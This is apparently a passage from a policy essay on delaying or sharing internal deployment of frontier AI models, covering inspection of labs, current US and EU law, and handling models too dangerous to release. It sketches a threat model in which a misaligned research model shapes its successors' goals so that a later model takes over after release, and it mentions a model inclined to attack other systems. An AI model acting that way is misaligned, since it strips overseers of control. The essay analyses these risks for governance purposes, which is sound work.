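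Suppose a lab finishes training a model on day 0. The lab reviews it for 10 days before letting staff use it, and needs 60 days to prepare a public release. Work on the successor starts on day 10 and would take 120 days with the new model. With the older model, research would go at 70% of that speed, roughly what reports from Anthropic's staff imply for a tool five months out of date.

| | No rule | 14-day wait after training | 90-day wait after training | 90 days in public first |
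|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Research use begins | Day 10 | Day 14 | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| Successor finished | Day 130 | Day 131 | Day 154 | Day 172 |

The public-deployment condition keeps the new model out of research for an extra 140 days but delays the successor by only 42, because the lab works 70% as fast with the older model as with the new one. Releasing the new model a month sooner would bring the successor forward by nine days. If the lab worked only 40% as fast with the older model, the condition would delay the successor by 84 days, and releasing a month sooner would save 18.

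The pressure to release therefore grows as each new model becomes a better researcher than the last, whereas without a rule the same improvement gives a leading lab more reason to keep the model to itself. The delays also add up. A lab that trained a new model every two months would have two or three waiting at any time, and its researchers would always use tools at least five months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this kind of restriction a deployment lag.

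A wait delays a lab only if it lasts longer than the testing the lab would do anyway. In the table, the 14-day wait mostly overlaps with the 10-day review, so it delays the start of research use by four days and the successor by about one day. If the review took 90 days, a 90-day wait after training would add no delay. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) intends this overlap, since it proposes a wait of 10 to 90 days to guarantee that much time for tests.

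The 90 days of public use start only at release, so they cannot overlap with tests before release. The condition would constrain a lab unless it already let the public use a model for three months before its own researchers did. Labs now give their researchers access first.

SB 27 counts the waiting period from the last change to the model's weights, so a lab could not release an early version, improve it for three months and then claim that the wait was over. But a lab that found a fault on day 80 would have to restart the wait if it retrained the model to fix it, so some labs would leave small faults alone. The law could exempt safety repairs, but then someone would have to check that a repair was not also an upgrade. annawang would let an auditor clear one named version early, but only to deal with a specific incident, such as damage by a harmful model that the new version could stop.

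### What would an inspector need to see?

A lab could give rivals the same model its staff use and still make it much less useful. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that labs often internally use versions that comply with any request, and that staff may let a model read private code, run programs and start training runs. A rival given the same model with strict filters, less reasoning time and no tools would have a much weaker research assistant.

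To detect this, an inspector could start by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the weights. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders can't currently confirm they are using the model an auditor tested. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component can have a hash. Matching hashes would show only that the weights were the same, so the inspector would also need the settings, filters and tools on each side. The inspector should also send identical research tasks through both interfaces without revealing which requests are tests.

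Rate limits are easier to catch. The inspector needs to know how many chip-hours the lab's researchers and each rival spent with the model, and how long their requests waited. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes logs that would contain most of this. A lab would record the chip-hours, user and time of every job, where relevant the model that ran it, and any research jobs that an internal request launched. The logs would leave out the text of requests from customers whose contracts forbid the lab to keep it. Rival labs would surely want such contracts, but the inspector could still count their tokens.

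If the law sets a price formula, the inspector can use invoices and the cost of running the model to check whether the lab followed it. The public-deployment condition would need a similar safeguard, or a lab could meet it by offering the model for 90 days at a price almost nobody would pay. A minimum amount of outside use would be a better requirement than days on the market, since people find faults by using a model.

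Unfinished versions are harder to regulate. A lab saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can work with a late one for weeks before anyone declares the model complete. annawang would cover a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. The inspector would need the hash and date of every checkpoint used internally for anything but testing. A sharing rule might require the lab to give rivals a new version every few days. It would be simpler to switch rivals to a new version whenever the lab switched its own staff.

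Even a finished model keeps changing inside a lab. In an example from Kwon and Casper, regulators assess a system in January, and engineers then retrain it every day and connect it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

Labs may be most tempted to evade the rule by using a small research model that falls outside its definition. SB 27 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a newly trained model below that threshold to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Under a sharing rule with the same threshold, a lab could keep its small research model secret and share the large one. A limit based on capability would prevent this. In one version that elifland and romeo describe, a lab could do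 research only with AIs no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. The inspector would then have to test every model that researchers used, including the small ones.

A lab could also move the research elsewhere. Under SB 27, a startup could do AI research with a big lab's newest model without any wait, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the lab. To detect this, an inspector would need to examine the lab's contracts, payments and purchases of startups as well as its computers.

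Most of these checks work only if the inspector knows about all the chips a lab uses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a delay on internal use requires an account of the lab's compute, because a cheating lab would run the model on chips nobody was monitoring. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheat could get around their basic reporting system, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to enforce a broad limit on research compute, but a lab needs much less compute to run one hidden model. Six percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equaled about 100,000 H100s, enough to run a secret model for a large research team.

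A lab would find it harder to conceal what its employees know than to conceal its chips. Hundreds of employees know which model they use at work, and some of them will later work for a rival. Rival labs would also have a strong incentive to report a lab whose researchers seemed to have a better model.

### How far does current law reach?

Current law would give an inspector little of this information. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper reviewed the relevant law in the European Union, California and New York, along with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

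California and New York come closest to tracking internal use, because they require regular reports on it. A large developer must also review its risk assessment before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. But neither state defines "extensively", the reports are confidential summaries that need not include test results, and neither law provides for independent verification of the reports. New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials there will know whom to ask, but not which models each developer is running.

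The EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. But a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service, so the exemption may or may not apply to a model that does a lab's research. The EU's code of practice covers a model's whole life cycle, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable. A company has to provide its detailed report on a model only when it puts that model on the market.

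The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but only if the department knew the model existed. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not cover one kept inside the company.

These laws impose more requirements on a lab that sells a model than on one that keeps it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the rules that could therefore widen the gap between labs' internal and public models. It raises the same concern about making labs liable for substantial harm, because an internal model can help build a dangerous successor without directly harming anyone. A sharing rule would tend to narrow the gap, but lawmakers would have to define internal use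 better than the states have.

Kwon and Casper describe two ways to decide when a law should apply to a model used inside a company. It could apply once the company relies on the model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This fits the purpose well, but regulators would depend on the company's own account. Or it could apply once the company has spent a fixed amount of compute running the model, which is easier to verify but could miss a small team doing important research. A sharing rule could use both, with access beginning when a lab first relied on a model for research or when its internal use passed the compute limit, whichever came first.

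Someone also has to report violations. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent. Neither law would likely protect an engineer who reported that rivals were getting an inferior version.

SB 27's limits would begin in April 2027, but Lifland and colleagues point out that it would not require independent checks of developers' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months later. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The deterrent depends largely on that percentage, which the bill doesn't yet give. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $30 million a month, less than the $90 million a month that exclusive use of a model was worth in the pricing example, so a lab would do better to break the rule and pay the fine. At one percent of annual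 revenue, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $670 million a day.

### A model too dangerous to release

A sharing rule is hardest to apply to a model that nobody outside the lab can safely have. Lawmakers could forbid the lab from using such a model, limit access to vetted rivals, or exempt the model and let the lab keep it to itself.

Exempting dangerous models from the sharing rule would reward labs for calling their models dangerous. Suppose a safe model would earn a lab $2 billion in sales, but is worth $3 billion to the lab if only its own researchers can use it. Without an exemption, the lab would share the model, sell it and earn $2 billion. With one, it could declare the model dangerous, give up the sales and keep the $3 billion advantage, gaining $1 billion by exaggerating the danger. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing internal-only use in November, and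 an exemption would make that choice more profitable.

If the exemption also barred the lab from using the model in capabilities research, the lab would earn nothing by falsely claiming that the model was dangerous. But a lab whose model was dangerous would then be tempted to understate the danger. It would earn $2 billion by calling the model safe, minus whatever it expected to pay for the harm, and nothing by admitting the danger. It might also avoid testing the model thoroughly. Whichever way the rule is written, someone with no stake in the answer has to decide how dangerous the model is.

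Patel thinks that a model unfit for the public is even less fit to build its successor, and would in effect forbid labs from using such a model for internal research. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives a more detailed reason. A model that automates AI research can shape the goals of the models it builds. If it is misaligned, a later model may be able to take over once it is released to the public, when it will probably be too late to intervene. Developers could release that later model because they mistake it for a safe one or because of competition.

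A ban on research use should still allow safety testing and defensive work, such as the software repairs that Anthropic's partners made with Mythos Preview. The weights would also remain on the lab's servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that merely storing a powerful model could be an unacceptable security risk, because someone might steal it. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier and forecasting a model's capabilities before training starts. If the forecast is bad enough, the lab should delay training until it can protect the model.

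Limiting access to vetted rivals would remove most of the reward for exaggerating a model's danger, since a lab that called its model dangerous would still have to share it with competitors. It would also keep the model from most criminals. This seems the best choice for a model that follows instructions reliably and is dangerous only if people misuse it. The risk of a spy gaining access would still rise with the number of labs. If each lab had an independent 3% chance a year of letting a spy use its access, the chance that at least one of five labs did so in a given year would be about 14%.

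If nobody can control a model, sharing it with rivals could be worse than exempting it from the rule. A shared model would help build successors at five labs instead of one, and could pass a hidden fault on to all of them. The lab should be allowed to test the model under close supervision, but not to use it for capabilities research or give it to other labs for that purpose.

### Finding faults sooner, and the cost in misuse and theft

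Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives some support to the claim that rivals could have found the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught such incidents because they arose much earlier in development. Access from the first day of internal use would give outsiders an earlier chance to find such problems.

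But Apollo Research also stresses that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A rival sending requests through an interface might have discovered that the model was inclined to attack other systems, but it could not have inspected OpenAI's test environment or checked whether the company's monitors covered every use. An evaluator with an employee's access could have done both. A few such evaluators would probably find more faults in a company's internal use of its models than would be found by giving every competitor access, and they would create less risk of misuse.

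The public can find faults that evaluators miss, because it uses a model in more ways than any group of evaluators does. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that releases also help more people defend themselves and understand what AI can do, and that access for a few outside partners provides only some of these benefits. It concludes that delaying releases reduces catastrophic misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect in the medium term and is probably harmful in the long term. Society may be less prepared if the public suddenly gets a much better model after a long wait than if it gets a series of smaller improvements.

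The type of misuse also matters. The essay suggests that defending against biological attacks is probably harder than defending against hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. That favors releasing a model once reliable biology filters are in place. Hacking filters hinder people repairing their own software, so for hacking it makes more sense to give software maintainers early access. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. But given what the model could do to other companies' software, delaying release by a few weeks to allow repairs seems well justified.

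The essay says the biggest drawback of public release may be that it speeds up AI research elsewhere, since others can use a model in their own work or distill it. Labs could reduce this effect by blocking research requests. They could not do so under a rule that made them share capabilities with rivals, because the access would be meant for research. If the rule also led American labs to build less capable models, foreign labs would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project expects any slowdown in the United States to have this effect.

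Giving rivals access to a model adds little to the risk that someone steals its weights, because the weights can stay on the owner's servers. But the inspector's detailed logs of every lab's experiments, data and use of rivals' models would be a new target. A thief could learn from them how several labs do their research, so the inspector would need security at least as good as the labs' own.
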